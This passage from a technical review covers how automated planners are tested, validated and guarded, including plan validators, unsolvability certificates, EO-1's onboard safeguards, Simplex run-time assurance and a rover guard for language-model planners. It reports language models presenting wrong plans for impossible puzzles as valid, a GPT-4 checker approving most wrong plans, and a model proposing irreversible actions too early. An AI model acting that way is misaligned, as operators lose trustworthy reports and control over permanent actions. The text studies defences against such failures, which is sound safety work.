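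The team ran thousands of tests in simple simulations, ten with the flight processor connected to a simulator, and eight that also included attitude-control hardware. At every stage the network's commands changed the simulated satellite's motion, which then determined the network's next input. Many traditional tests use recorded inputs, which stay the same whatever the software does, so they cannot show how a bad decision affects later ones.

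The ten processor tests revealed an error in how pointing commands were calculated and showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. In orbit, the satellite followed its target until the Sun came too close, then turned away to protect the sensor. This closely matched its behaviour in the ground tests.

However, Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, when they could rerun the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting state. The match shows that the simulators were accurate for this manoeuvre, but it is weaker evidence that the team could have predicted the flight. A controller that only chooses a direction is also much easier to simulate than a planner that schedules a whole mission.

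### Which gaps have closed

Smith and colleagues ended their 2000 paper with a list of problems they had been unable to solve. Researchers have since made the most progress on running more tests and finding the causes of failures.

| Need in 2000 | Closed? | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a much wider range of inputs | Largely | Fuzzers can generate the inputs, and oracles can judge the results |
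| Test values chosen by analysis instead of intuition | Partly | Guided searches find dangerous states for learned policies |
| Automatic diagnosis of failures | Partly | A search can locate a policy's bad decision, but this does not explain why a planner found no plan |
| Proof that a test method finds more bugs | Partly | Mazouni and colleagues checked one method's results and could not confirm its advantage |
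| Detection of impossible goals | Partly | Simple checks catch some cases; the general problem is at least as hard as planning |
| A measure of how well tests cover a domain model | Partly | Teams can count the constraints they exercise, but the main aircraft and spacecraft standards set no specific measure for planners |
| Assurance that the requirements are complete | No | Tests can only check requirements that someone has written |

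Smith and colleagues suggested measuring coverage by counting how many of the model's constraints the tests exercise, in each of the ways those constraints can apply. Remote Agent's oracle already produced much of the necessary information. They also proposed testing goals that compete for the same resource. For the satellite, this might mean one test in which images alone fill the memory and another in which images and engineering data fill it together. Finally, they proposed automating the analysis of slack in a plan, which the engineers had done by hand to find critical start times.

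Counting constraints is the easiest of these measures to adopt, and a customer can reasonably ask for it. The measure suggested earlier for aircraft software, which requires a test that fails when a condition is missing, is stronger but takes more work. Neither covers a condition the modeller forgot to write.

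## Checking every plan with an independent program

Tests cover a sample of the problems a planner may meet, while a plan validator checks every plan the planner produces before the machine acts on it. Remote Agent's test oracle checked a few hundred plans per release on the ground, and a validator can keep checking plans for as long as the machine is in service. If the validator rejects a plan, the machine has no usable plan, as after a convergence failure, and needs the same safe fallback.

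### Why checking is easier than planning

Classical planning, in which actions have fixed effects and the planner knows the starting state, is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with its size, however long it takes. "Complete" means a fast method for classical planning would give a fast method for everything else in PSPACE. Every known general planner can take exponential time.

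A validator does not search, because the plan has already made all the choices. It goes through the plan once:

1. Begin with the starting state, *s*₀.
2. Take the next action, *a*. If its conditions do not hold in the current state *s*, reject the plan and report the step.
3. Otherwise, update the state to (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where del(*a*) is the set of facts the action makes false and add(*a*) is the set it makes true.
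4. After the last action, accept the plan if the goal holds. Otherwise, reject it.

Here is the check on the satellite's correct plan, next to the plan that turns home with the cover open:

| Step | Good plan | State afterwards | Bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn to target | At target, cover closed, no image | Same |
| 2 | Open cover | At target, cover open, no image | Same |
| 3 | Take image | At target, cover open, image stored | Same |
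| 4 | Close cover | At target, cover closed, image stored | Turn home: rejected, because the cover is open |
| 5 | Turn home | Home, cover closed, image stored: goal reached | – |

For twenty targets, the validator looks up 122 conditions over 81 steps and then checks 21 goal facts. The planner may have to search among about 44 million states.

Longer plans take longer to check, and even a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and a validator must check each one. Few mission plans come close to that length.

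### VAL, time and continuous change

VAL is the validator that most planning competitions use. Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox wrote it to check plans in PDDL, including plans whose actions take time and overlap.

An action with a duration can have conditions that must hold when it starts, when it ends, or throughout. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) describes a validator that splits each action into an instantaneous start and end, then sorts all these moments by time. At each moment, the validator checks the conditions and applies the effects. Between consecutive moments, it checks the conditions that must hold throughout the running actions.

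Suppose an image takes 60 seconds to capture and the cover must stay open throughout, but the plan starts closing the cover after 50 seconds. The cover is open when each action starts, so a validator that checked only starting conditions would accept the plan. The full method rejects it because the cover is not open for the last 10 seconds.

Two actions that happen at the same instant can also interfere, for example if one changes a fact that the other needs. VAL requires a minimum gap, set by the user, between such actions. Abdulaziz and Koller point out that too large a gap makes VAL reject otherwise valid plans. Their own validator calculates with exact fractions and accepts any gap above zero. This is mathematically simpler, but it can accept plans that are impractical to execute. For example, it would pass a plan that starts an exposure one microsecond after the cover opens, though few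 executives could time the actions so precisely. The team should base the gap on the executive's real timing, and write it into the domain model if the validator has no setting for it.

Quantities that change continuously are harder to check. Suppose the satellite's battery charge, in per cent, follows 40 − 20*t* + 5*t*² over four hours, as the satellite passes through Earth's shadow and back into sunlight. The charge is 40% at both the start and the end. If it must stay above 25%, checking only those two points finds nothing wrong, but the charge is below the limit between hours 1 and 3. The validator must use the formula to find where the curve crosses the limit. VAL can do this for some kinds of curve, but such features make a validator larger and harder to inspect.

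### Who checks the checker?

In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) describe what they believe was the first plan validator formally proved correct. They wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every logical step. The main theorem is that the validator accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan solves it.

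The theorem is useful only if its definition of a valid plan is correct, which people still have to check by reading it. The definition takes 50 lines in Isabelle/HOL. The corresponding code takes 224 lines in VAL and 163 in INVAL, a validator that Patrik Haslum wrote to follow the official definition of PDDL closely. The proof does not cover the parser, the code that reads the files, or the code that displays the result.

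Comparing the three validators exposed errors in the older two:

- VAL crashed on 111 of the competition problems.
- VAL could accept a wrong plan by confusing two facts. If an action required the fact (P OA OB), VAL treated (P O AOB) as meeting the condition. The two look identical once the spaces are gone.
- VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action with no conditions.
- INVAL ran forever on models with circular type definitions if its type checker was on.

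The second error is the most dangerous because it lets a bad plan through. The error never appeared on the competition problems, so years of use on standard benchmarks would not have revealed it. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs to the developers, but a team using VAL should still try this example on its own copy, particularly if software generates the object names in its domain model.

The proof does not slow checking much. The slowest check on the competition plans took about five seconds with the verified validator, 0.6 seconds with VAL and 51 seconds with INVAL. Abdulaziz and Koller's verified validator for plans with durations was slower than VAL but never took more than a second, and it gave the same result as VAL on every plan.

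Neither verified validator handles continuously changing quantities, so a team that has to track battery charge still needs VAL or a similar tool. Where a verified validator does cover the model, it is worth running it alongside VAL and investigating any disagreement. The first verified validator is free to use, and *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) added a verified checker for the input format of Fast Downward, a widely used planner.

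### Proof-carrying plans

A planner can also send a proof with its plan, so that the receiver checks the proof. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) translates plans into Agda, a programming language in which a program's type can specify what the program achieves. For the satellite, the type would specify that the plan starts with the satellite pointing home and ends with the image stored and the satellite pointing home again. Agda accepts the plan only if the proof shows that the plan has this type.

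The plan is then also a program, which Agda's tools can compile and a robot can run. This removes the need to translate a checked plan into commands, a step that could introduce new errors. Hill and colleagues also show how to add limits to the type, such as an energy budget that each action reduces by one unit. The guarantee assumes that each action on the real machine does what the model describes.

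Generating a proof took less than 0.1 seconds in tests, but checking it took between 10 and 42 seconds for plans of only 9 to 24 actions. Most of this time was avoidable; for example, 838 of the 887 steps in one proof only carried forward facts that an action had not changed. Until someone shortens the proofs, an ordinary validator is the better choice for most teams because it can check a plan's validity much faster.

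The work also uncovered an ambiguity in PDDL. Suppose a plan moves a car from the museum to the museum. The action makes "the car is at the museum" both false and true. Hill and colleagues found that planners produce different results in this case. Agda rejects the plan, while the verified validators remove facts before adding them and so leave the car at the museum. A team should try a few such cases on its planner and its validator, since a plan can pass the check and still have a different result under the planner's rules.

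### When the planner reports that no plan exists

If the planner reports that there is no plan, a validator has nothing to check. A false report can still do harm, because operators may give up an observation that was possible. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz) reports that a state-of-the-art planner sometimes wrongly claims that a problem has no plan of a certain length. Some planners use general search tools that also give a validator nothing to check when they find no plan. In *GRAVITAS*, for example, Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019) plan an underwater vehicle's surveys with a model checker, which returns a sequence of actions if the goal is reachable and otherwise just "no".

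A certificate of unsolvability is evidence, checkable by a separate program, that a planner is right when it reports that no plan exists. In its simplest form, the certificate describes a set of states that contains the starting state but no goal state. No action leads out of the set, so the machine can never reach the goal.

Suppose the modeller leaves "close cover" out of the satellite's table. The certificate can be the single statement that if the satellite holds the image, it is pointing at the target with the cover open. This is true at the start because there is no image. Taking the image keeps it true because the satellite must be at the target with the cover open to take one. After that, the satellite cannot turn, because turning requires a closed cover. The goal requires the satellite to hold the image while pointing home, which contradicts the statement. A checker only has to examine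 the four remaining actions, and a similar statement would work for twenty targets. The operators then know to look for a mistake in the model instead of giving the planner more time.

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless NP and PSPACE, two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different, are the same.

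Programs that check certificates have bugs too. Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, reports a critical one in Helve, an earlier checker written in C++. Helve was supposed to check that one set of actions lay inside another, but it loaded the second set twice and compared it with itself, so the check always passed. Helve could therefore have accepted a suitably constructed certificate "proving" that a solvable problem had no plan. Nicodemus found the bug while writing a verified checker in Lean 4, another proof assistant. The thesis gives no timings because parts of that checker were still missing, but the project's page, *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, now describes it as implemented and verified.

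SAT-based planners, such as the one that Abdulaziz and Kurz tested, turn the question "is there a plan of this length?" into a logical formula. To show that the answer is no, they can list steps that lead from the formula to a contradiction. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) illustrates this with four statements that cannot all be true:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

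If *x* were false, statement 1 would require *y* and statement 2 would rule it out, so *x* must be true. But then statement 3 requires *y* and statement 4 rules it out, so the four statements cannot all be true. In newer certificate formats, each step lists the earlier statements it uses, in order. The checker therefore does no searching and can be small enough for people to verify.

### Unsolvable problems with durations

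Wang and Abdulaziz's system handles planning problems in which actions take time. It translates the problem into a network of timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. An unverified model checker then searches for a way to reach the goal and, if it finds none, produces a certificate for a verified program to check. Wang and Abdulaziz proved that the automata can reproduce every valid plan, so if the automata cannot reach the goal, no plan exists. Users do not have to trust the model checker, but they do have to trust the parser and the program that fills in general actions with particular objects, both of which are unverified.

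The system certified 75 of 397 unsolvable problems, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory for each. Of those 75, 68 came from a single family of problems about robots moving pallets. Unverified tools settled between 2 and 146. The fairest comparison is probably with UPPAAL, an established model checker that also explores states, which settled 66. Requiring verified answers therefore seems to reduce coverage only slightly, but the system still failed on four problems out of five, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. Any mission that relies on these certificates needs a procedure for when the system produces neither a plan nor a certificate.

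### Proving that a plan is the cheapest

A validator can calculate a plan's cost but can't determine whether a lower-cost plan exists. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) adds a second certificate, a proof of optimality. The validator first confirms the plan and its cost, *B*. A separate program then checks the proof that no plan costs less than *B*.

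The proof gives a minimum cost for reaching each state. For the satellite, where every action costs one step, the minimum costs could be:

| State | Minimum cost |
|---|---|
| Home, cover closed, no image | 0 |
| Home, cover open, no image | 1 |
| At target, cover closed, no image | 1 |
| At target, cover open, no image | 2 |
| At target, cover open, image stored | 3 |
| At target, cover closed, image stored | 4 |
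| Home, cover closed, image stored | 5 |
| Home, cover open, image stored | 6 |

The checker confirms that the starting state's number is 0 and that no single action raises the number by more than one. The satellite therefore needs at least as many steps to reach a state as that state's number in the table. Both goal states have numbers of 5 or more, so no plan is shorter than the five-step one. For large problems, the certificate uses arithmetic constraints to describe groups of states instead of listing each state.

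Dold and colleagues show how A*, the standard search method for finding optimal plans, can record this proof as it runs. For the two methods of estimating distance to the goal that they analysed, they show mathematically that recording the proof multiplies the running time by at most a constant, however large the problem. That constant could be 1.1 or 10, so a developer would have to measure the slowdown before putting the method on a slow flight processor.

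For most missions, a certificate that no plan exists is more useful than a certificate that a plan is optimal. A slightly inefficient plan wastes some observing time, but wrongly concluding that no plan exists can mean losing the whole observation. Proving that a plan is optimal also doesn't show that it is safe.

### How well language models plan

Language models can write plans directly from a description of the problem, but their early results were poor. In 2023, a group at Arizona State University that included Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati found that GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of simple block-stacking puzzles. The group tested o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, a year later. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave newer models 360 harder problems from eight competition domains and checked the plans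 with VAL.

| Year | Planner | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Stacking blocks | About 34% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | The same kind of block puzzles | About 98% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | Block puzzles with misleading names | About 53% |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | Eight competition domains | 57% |
| 2025 | LAMA, a conventional planner | The same eight domains | 57% |

GPT-5 thus matched LAMA, a past winner of the planning competition. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in the problems with meaningless ones, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems. The change does not affect LAMA, which does not use the meanings of names. Much stronger language models have come out since, and the best ones would probably score higher.

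The two kinds of planner also fail differently, which the scores do not show. When LAMA fails, it normally returns nothing, and the machine can use its fallback. A language model may return a plausible plan that does not work. The Arizona group also gave o1-preview block puzzles with no solution. The model recognised only 27% of them as impossible, and for 54% it produced a complete plan, which was necessarily wrong. A validator would have rejected all of those plans, but it could not have shown the operators that the puzzles were impossible.

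### Generate and check

In a generate-and-check loop, a language model proposes a plan and a validator checks it. If the plan fails, the validator reports which step went wrong and why, and the language model proposes another.

In 2023, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati tested whether feedback improved GPT-4's plans on 100 block puzzles, allowing up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 puzzles without feedback, 55 when a second copy of GPT-4 checked its plans, and 88 when the plan-checking program VAL checked them. The second copy approved 38 of the 45 wrong plans it checked.

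If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, 15 attempts would have solved nearly every puzzle. GPT-4 solved only 88, so it must have kept failing on the same ones. A team should not estimate a loop's success by multiplying the chances for each attempt, and should limit the number of rounds.

Each round also takes time and money. In the 2024 tests, o1-preview cost about 42 cents a puzzle, while Fast Downward solved the same puzzles in about a quarter of a second each on an ordinary computer. Prices have fallen since, but a conventional planner is still a good choice for a spacecraft that must replan within seconds on its own processor.

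The language model can also help a planner search instead of writing the plan itself. In another 2025 study, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write short programs that estimate how far a state is from the goal, and a conventional planner used these estimates to guide its search. A bad estimate can slow the planner down but cannot make it return an incorrect plan, because the planner still applies the domain model at every step. This approach solved more problems than asking the language models for plans directly.

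The same division of labour works for the checkers. Claude models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend Wang and Abdulaziz's system to numbers such as battery levels. Isabelle checked the proofs, so it matters little who wrote them. People should still read the definitions and the statements of the main theorems, because Isabelle would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

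### Do language models need an outside checker?

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan by themselves and cannot reliably check their own plans. Models scored lower on puzzles when the names in them were changed, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models were recalling familiar solutions instead of working them out. They proposed having the models generate candidate plans and sound outside programs check them.

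The first half of this argument has not held up. A system can plan, in any sense that matters to a user, if it solves as many competition problems as LAMA. The names used in a problem still affect the results, but solving most of the same problems with meaningless names takes more than recall. Defenders of the argument can reply that an outside checker helped to produce this skill, because reasoning models were trained on problems with checkable answers. That may be true, but it only explains how the models learned to plan.

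An outside checker is worthwhile whichever side of this dispute is right. A benchmark score is an average over many problems, but an operator needs to know whether today's plan is sound. At 20 plans a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce a bad plan about every 50 days, which is too often. A validator can catch a bad plan in about a second if the plan violates the domain model. Better language models will save time because fewer plans will be rejected, but checking each plan will be no less worthwhile.

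A larger obstacle is that many tasks people give to language models have no formal domain model. A simulator and human drivers checked the AI-planned drives on Mars. To use a validator, a team must first write a domain model. If the same language model writes both the domain model and the plan, one misunderstanding could produce a faulty plan that passes validation.

### What can still go wrong after a plan passes

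Suppose that one plan in 100 breaks the domain model, and one in 10,000 obeys the model but is bad because the model is wrong. At 20 plans a day, a machine without a validator runs a bad plan about every five days. A perfect validator extends that interval to about 500 days. Further work on the validator or the planner cannot make the interval longer, so the next step should be to improve the domain model.

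The validator may also share errors with the planner even when different people wrote the two programs. If both use the same parser, and the parser drops the last condition in the domain model, both will lose "cover closed" from the turn home, the last action in the satellite's table. The planner will return the four-step plan and the validator will accept it, although the domain model on file is correct. The validator should have its own parser. It should also be able to print the model as it has read it, so that an engineer can compare the printout with the original. The comparison is worth making even with a verified validator, because the proofs do not cover the parser.

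Finally, a check applies to the starting state that the validator received. If the cover motor fails during the second step, the rest of the plan is no longer valid. The executive can rerun the validator on the remaining steps, using the current sensor readings as the starting state. With the cover still closed, the validator would reject the plan at "take image". But if the cover stops just short of fully closed and the sensor reports it as closed, the plan also passes the second check.

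## Guarding the system while a plan runs

A plan can pass every check and become dangerous later, when a cover sticks, a sensor fails or an operator changes a setting. The system therefore needs an onboard safeguard that checks each step as it happens, and blocks the step or takes control if the step would cause harm. NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite is a well-documented example. It had cost over $100 million and been in orbit for about three years when an onboard planner first commanded an observation in January 2004.

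### Four safeguards on Earth Observing-1

The EO-1 satellite had two cameras behind covers. Its planner, CASPER, scheduled observations and transmissions over tens of minutes. Its executive, SCL, expanded each activity into commands and reacted to events within seconds. The satellite's original flight software then carried out the commands as if they had come from the ground, and could reject dangerous ones.

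In a hazard analysis, specialists in each part of the spacecraft listed the ways the new software could damage it, then proposed safeguards in four places. Cichy, Chien and colleagues, in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, give the results for two of the hazards:

| Safeguard | A camera overheats because it stays on too long | A camera points at the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Match each "on" command with the next "off" command and check the time between them | Check where the spacecraft points whenever the covers are open |
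| Planner | Include both commands in every observation, within the time limit | Schedule turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Time the camera and switch it off if it stays on too long | Refuse to start a turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Switch the camera off | Put the spacecraft into a safe mode if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

The main camera, Hyperion, could stay on for at most 19 minutes. Suppose a plan switches it on at 12:00 and off at 12:10, but the "off" command gets lost. The first two safeguards find nothing wrong because the plan contains both commands. The executive's timer should switch the camera off by 12:19. If the executive has crashed, the flight software is the last defence. It monitors the camera's temperature, as Tran, Chien and colleagues explain in *Safe Agents in Space*, so it could help even if the 19-minute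 figure were wrong.

The planner and executive ran on the data recorder's processor, which kept their crashes from affecting the main computer. All their commands passed through one piece of software that operators could shut off, much as a single command could switch off Remote Agent.

The developers generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's domain model. The executive tested these conditions against current sensor readings, whereas the planner had only predictions. The checks could therefore catch engine and execution errors, but they could not catch model errors, and neither could a validator that uses the planner's model. One published example shows how a model error could spread to a check. The text and code comments say that Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration, but the model and the check generated from it both require the cover to be closed.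 This may be only a slip in the paper, but comparing the executive with the model would not reveal such an error.

### Six simulated years in six months

The team first had the planner build command sequences for old science requests and compared them with those ground staff had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the engineers looked for a constraint the model had missed. They also replayed recorded telemetry to the software to check its assumptions about when each command took effect.

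Testing the planner on old requests could not cover everything it might do. If each of 36 parameters has only a normal and a failed value, there are 2³⁶ possible tests, or about 69 billion. At two hours each, they would take one computer about 16 million years. NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* lists 38 parameters, which would require four times as many tests.

The team instead started from a typical week of operations and varied it. Random tests drew most values from an acceptable range around the normal value. Other tests favoured extreme values or changed the spacecraft's state partway through. In the first six months of testing, the team simulated more than six years of operations.

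A separate safety monitor checked for violations in many of these tests. Its developers built it without knowing the planner's or executive's models. It read only the output commands and tracked each safety rule with a small state machine. For the overheating rule, such a machine would start a timer at the "on" command and report a violation if "off" did not follow within 19 minutes. The monitor could therefore find a condition that the modellers had left out, but not a hazard that the specialists had overlooked, because its rules came from the same safety review.

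Before a new release could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for:

- one simulated year on workstations
- one month on small computers with the flight operating system
- one week on the flight testbeds.

A year of simulation without failures shows, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur less than about three times a year, provided the simulation resembles flight.

### What went wrong in orbit

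By July 2005, NASA JPL had counted about 25 anomalies in 22 months, or roughly 14 a year. Many were minor, some were operators' mistakes, and only four led to lost images. Even so, the rate suggests that the tests did not resemble flight closely enough. Model errors were the most common type. Testing missed many of them because the team had no high-fidelity testbed and its simulators were based on wrong assumptions about the spacecraft.

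| Date | What went wrong | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | A timing bug made a successful processing step look like a failure | The executive blocked the next step and the planner removed a later one | The experiment failed |
| July 2004 | The executive required a correct transmitter voltage before switching the transmitter on, but the reading was valid only afterwards | The executive refused to transmit, then refused to erase the images | Operators sent the images by hand |
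| August 2004 | The planner scheduled the recorder to stop too soon after the cameras | The executive's check used old data and passed | The recorder stopped a couple of seconds early |
| January 2005 | Operators switched the transmitter on for an unscheduled contact | The planner saw a conflict and deleted the next contact | The satellite missed a contact |
| 21 February 2005 | Two observations overlapped and left the spacecraft in an abnormal state | The planner kept deleting later observations | 11 images lost |
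| 26 February 2005 | A busy processor delayed the news that a cover had closed | The executive sent the "close" command again | No harm |
| June 2005 | Two observations overlapped and the planner opened the covers without scheduling them to close | The executive closed the covers before a turn | No harm to the cameras |

The June anomaly was almost the same as the failure of the four-step plan in the satellite example. The planner removed the later observations but kept the turn back towards Earth. The executive checked the covers, found them open, and closed them before letting the spacecraft turn.

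Overlapping observations had also caused the loss of 11 images in February. Engineers then patched the scheduling software, but the patch evidently did not cover the June case. An independent check at execution is valuable because it works even when engineers have misunderstood a fault in the planner or only partly repaired it.

The August anomaly shows a limit of such checks. The executive had the right rule but applied it to data that was a few seconds old. For some time-critical commands, it skipped several checks because the data arrived too slowly. A reviewer should ask how old each reading may be and which commands skip checks.

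The planner stayed in use on EO-1 despite these problems. The software ran the satellite around the clock from January 2005, and NASA JPL credits it with saving about $1 million a year in operating costs.

### An untrusted planner with a trusted fallback

Run-time assurance is a more general way to guard a machine. A trusted monitor watches a less trusted component and switches to a safe fallback when needed. Engineers often call this arrangement Simplex, after a design from the 1990s. In that design, developers certify the fallback and the switching logic in advance but leave the complex controller uncertified, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea. The aircraft has a complex main controller and a simpler one, based on the 747's control laws, that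 keeps the plane within the older design's limits.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that machines that learn need such guards because testing and proof beforehand cannot anticipate every situation. The same reasoning applies to search-based planners.

The hardest part is the rule for switching. Suppose a planner steers a driverless vehicle, and the fallback is to brake to a stop. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, the vehicle needs this distance:

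*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A vehicle moving at 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², travels 5 metres before the brakes act and 12.5 metres while braking. If it does not speed up during the delay, the fallback must take over no later than 17.5 metres from an obstacle. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, it reaches 11 m/s and needs about 20.4 metres to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs another metre or so, because the vehicle may pass the takeover point just after a check.

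Before releasing a system with the classic design, engineers work out all the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. The monitor then switches to the fallback at the edge of that region. Working out these states is straightforward for one vehicle and one wall, but much harder for a machine with many interacting parts. Alternatively, the guard can check the fallback during operation. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the guard calculates where the command would leave it and whether it could still stop from there. If it could, the guard stores that stopping manoeuvre and allows the command. Otherwise, the vehicle follows the last stored manoeuvre.

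Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that run-time checks of this kind can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft never collided. However, less analysis beforehand means more calculation in operation. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) discusses this trade-off. A slow spacecraft processor may not have the capacity for the extra calculation.

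The guard should also keep working when the planner's computer fails. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts the fallback and the switch on a separate chip. The chip also monitors the timing of the main controller's tasks, so that it can switch to the fallback if malware has altered them.

ASTM F3269 is a voluntary standard for run-time assurance in aircraft. ASTM first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened its scope in 2021. The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function and surrounds it with a component that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch. An applicant still has to justify the equivalent of the 17.5 metres, including the delay and the braking figure behind it, because this structure alone does not make an aircraft safe.

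### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best evidence that automatic takeovers save lives comes from fighter aircraft fitted with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system guards against errors by a pilot rather than a planner. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Unlike ACAS X, which only advises the pilot, Auto GCAS flies the manoeuvre itself, although Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

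The US Air Force introduced the system on F-16s in 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The totals probably differ because they date from different times, since an earlier AFRL count was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that one of the pilots had lost consciousness.

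AFRL also states that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those crashes. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. However, the 98% is an estimate of what the system can do, and a count of saves leaves out equipped aircraft that crashed anyway and pull-ups that nobody needed. Anyone assessing a similar guard should ask how many accidents it prevented, how many it failed to prevent, and how often it intervened unnecessarily.

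Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than most guards for planners, because the ground does not move, the map changes little, and a fast jet can usually climb away. A planner's guard may have to protect against several hazards at once, each with a different safe response.

### A lunar robot that confirms irreversible steps

A planner based on a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) can devise unforeseen repairs, but nobody can verify them before launch. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for such a planner and tests it on a simulated rover at a base near the Moon's south pole.

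In one mission, a power unit has shut down because one of its modules failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare is faulty too. A neighbouring unit that is still powered has working modules, but pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The rover needs approval from Earth to remove one, and a reply takes about five minutes.

The guard, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), treats every fact as true, false or undecided. Only trusted survey data and measurements can settle a fact. The inventory and the model's own statements cannot. AKR then applies a different rule to each kind of action:

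- The rover may take a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's conditions is false. It can look for a part where the inventory lists it, because a wrong entry costs only time.
- The rover may take an irreversible action only if it knows that every condition is true. Approval from Earth is one of the conditions for removing the module.

If a condition for an irreversible action is undecided, AKR finds the quickest set of measurements that can settle it in time. For example, a rover takes 5.7 seconds to read a part's serial plate and 308.5 seconds to ask Earth. If Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the rover must send its request within the first 616.5 seconds. If the request is too late or Earth refuses, the rover stops and reports which action it cannot take. Huang and colleagues prove that, if the measurements are correct, no irreversible action will start when one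 of its conditions is false, whatever the planner proposes.

They compared AKR with two older rules for acting on uncertain facts:

| Rule | Reversible actions | Irreversible actions | Trials with a hazardous action | Median time, relative to the fastest run | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-replanner | Confirm first | Confirm first | None | 1.50 | 25 of 27 |
| FF-Replan | Act on assumptions | Act on assumptions | 7% | 1.13 | 24 of 27 |
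| AKR | Act on assumptions | Confirm first | None | 1.10 | 25 of 27 |

The hazard figures come from 21,000 simplified trials of each rule, which used correct measurements and a conventional search planner. The time and completion figures come from detailed simulations in which the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did the planning. In 58 detailed runs with AKR, the model proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times and the testers inserted four more such proposals, and AKR held back all 23. Under FF-Replan, the rover carried out all 21 premature proposals, eight of which were hazardous.

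Huang and colleagues also tested hand-written procedures that used PLEXIL, a NASA language for executing plans, with and without the EUROPA planner. On seven missions with unexpected complications, AKR completed 20 of 21 runs and the original procedures completed none. This comparison favours AKR because the procedures were not written to handle those complications. After engineers revised them for six of the missions, PLEXIL alone completed four and the version with EUROPA completed all six. The revisions took about 39 minutes for PLEXIL alone and 224 minutes for the version with EUROPA. On routine deliveries, the procedures took about 8 minutes, compared with 20 for AKR.

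The mission clock stopped while the language model was computing. Its planning calls took a median of 744 seconds per run, longer than the 616.5 seconds available for a request to Earth. On a real rover, slow planning would not make AKR allow an unsafe action, but it could leave many repairs unfinished.

The proof also depends on correct measurements. About 0.7% of readings in the detailed simulations were wrong. In the simplified trials, AKR took no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, but took them in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5% and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. Those trials treated errors as independent, but long shadows at the lunar pole could spoil several camera readings at once.

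A more basic weakness is the way AKR classifies actions. It treats an action as reversible if the rover can undo the action's normal effects, and assumes that attempting an action when its required conditions are not met does no harm. The satellite's turn home would count as reversible, because the satellite can turn back. AKR could then allow the turn without confirming that the cover is closed, and sunlight could destroy the camera. The rover had a similar problem. Five of the 58 runs ended because it dropped parts during "reversible" pick-and-place actions and could not lift them from the ground. A team using this approach should also ask what happens if each action fails or starts under the wrong conditions, and require confirmation if the result would be permanent damage.

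### Blind spots and needless switching

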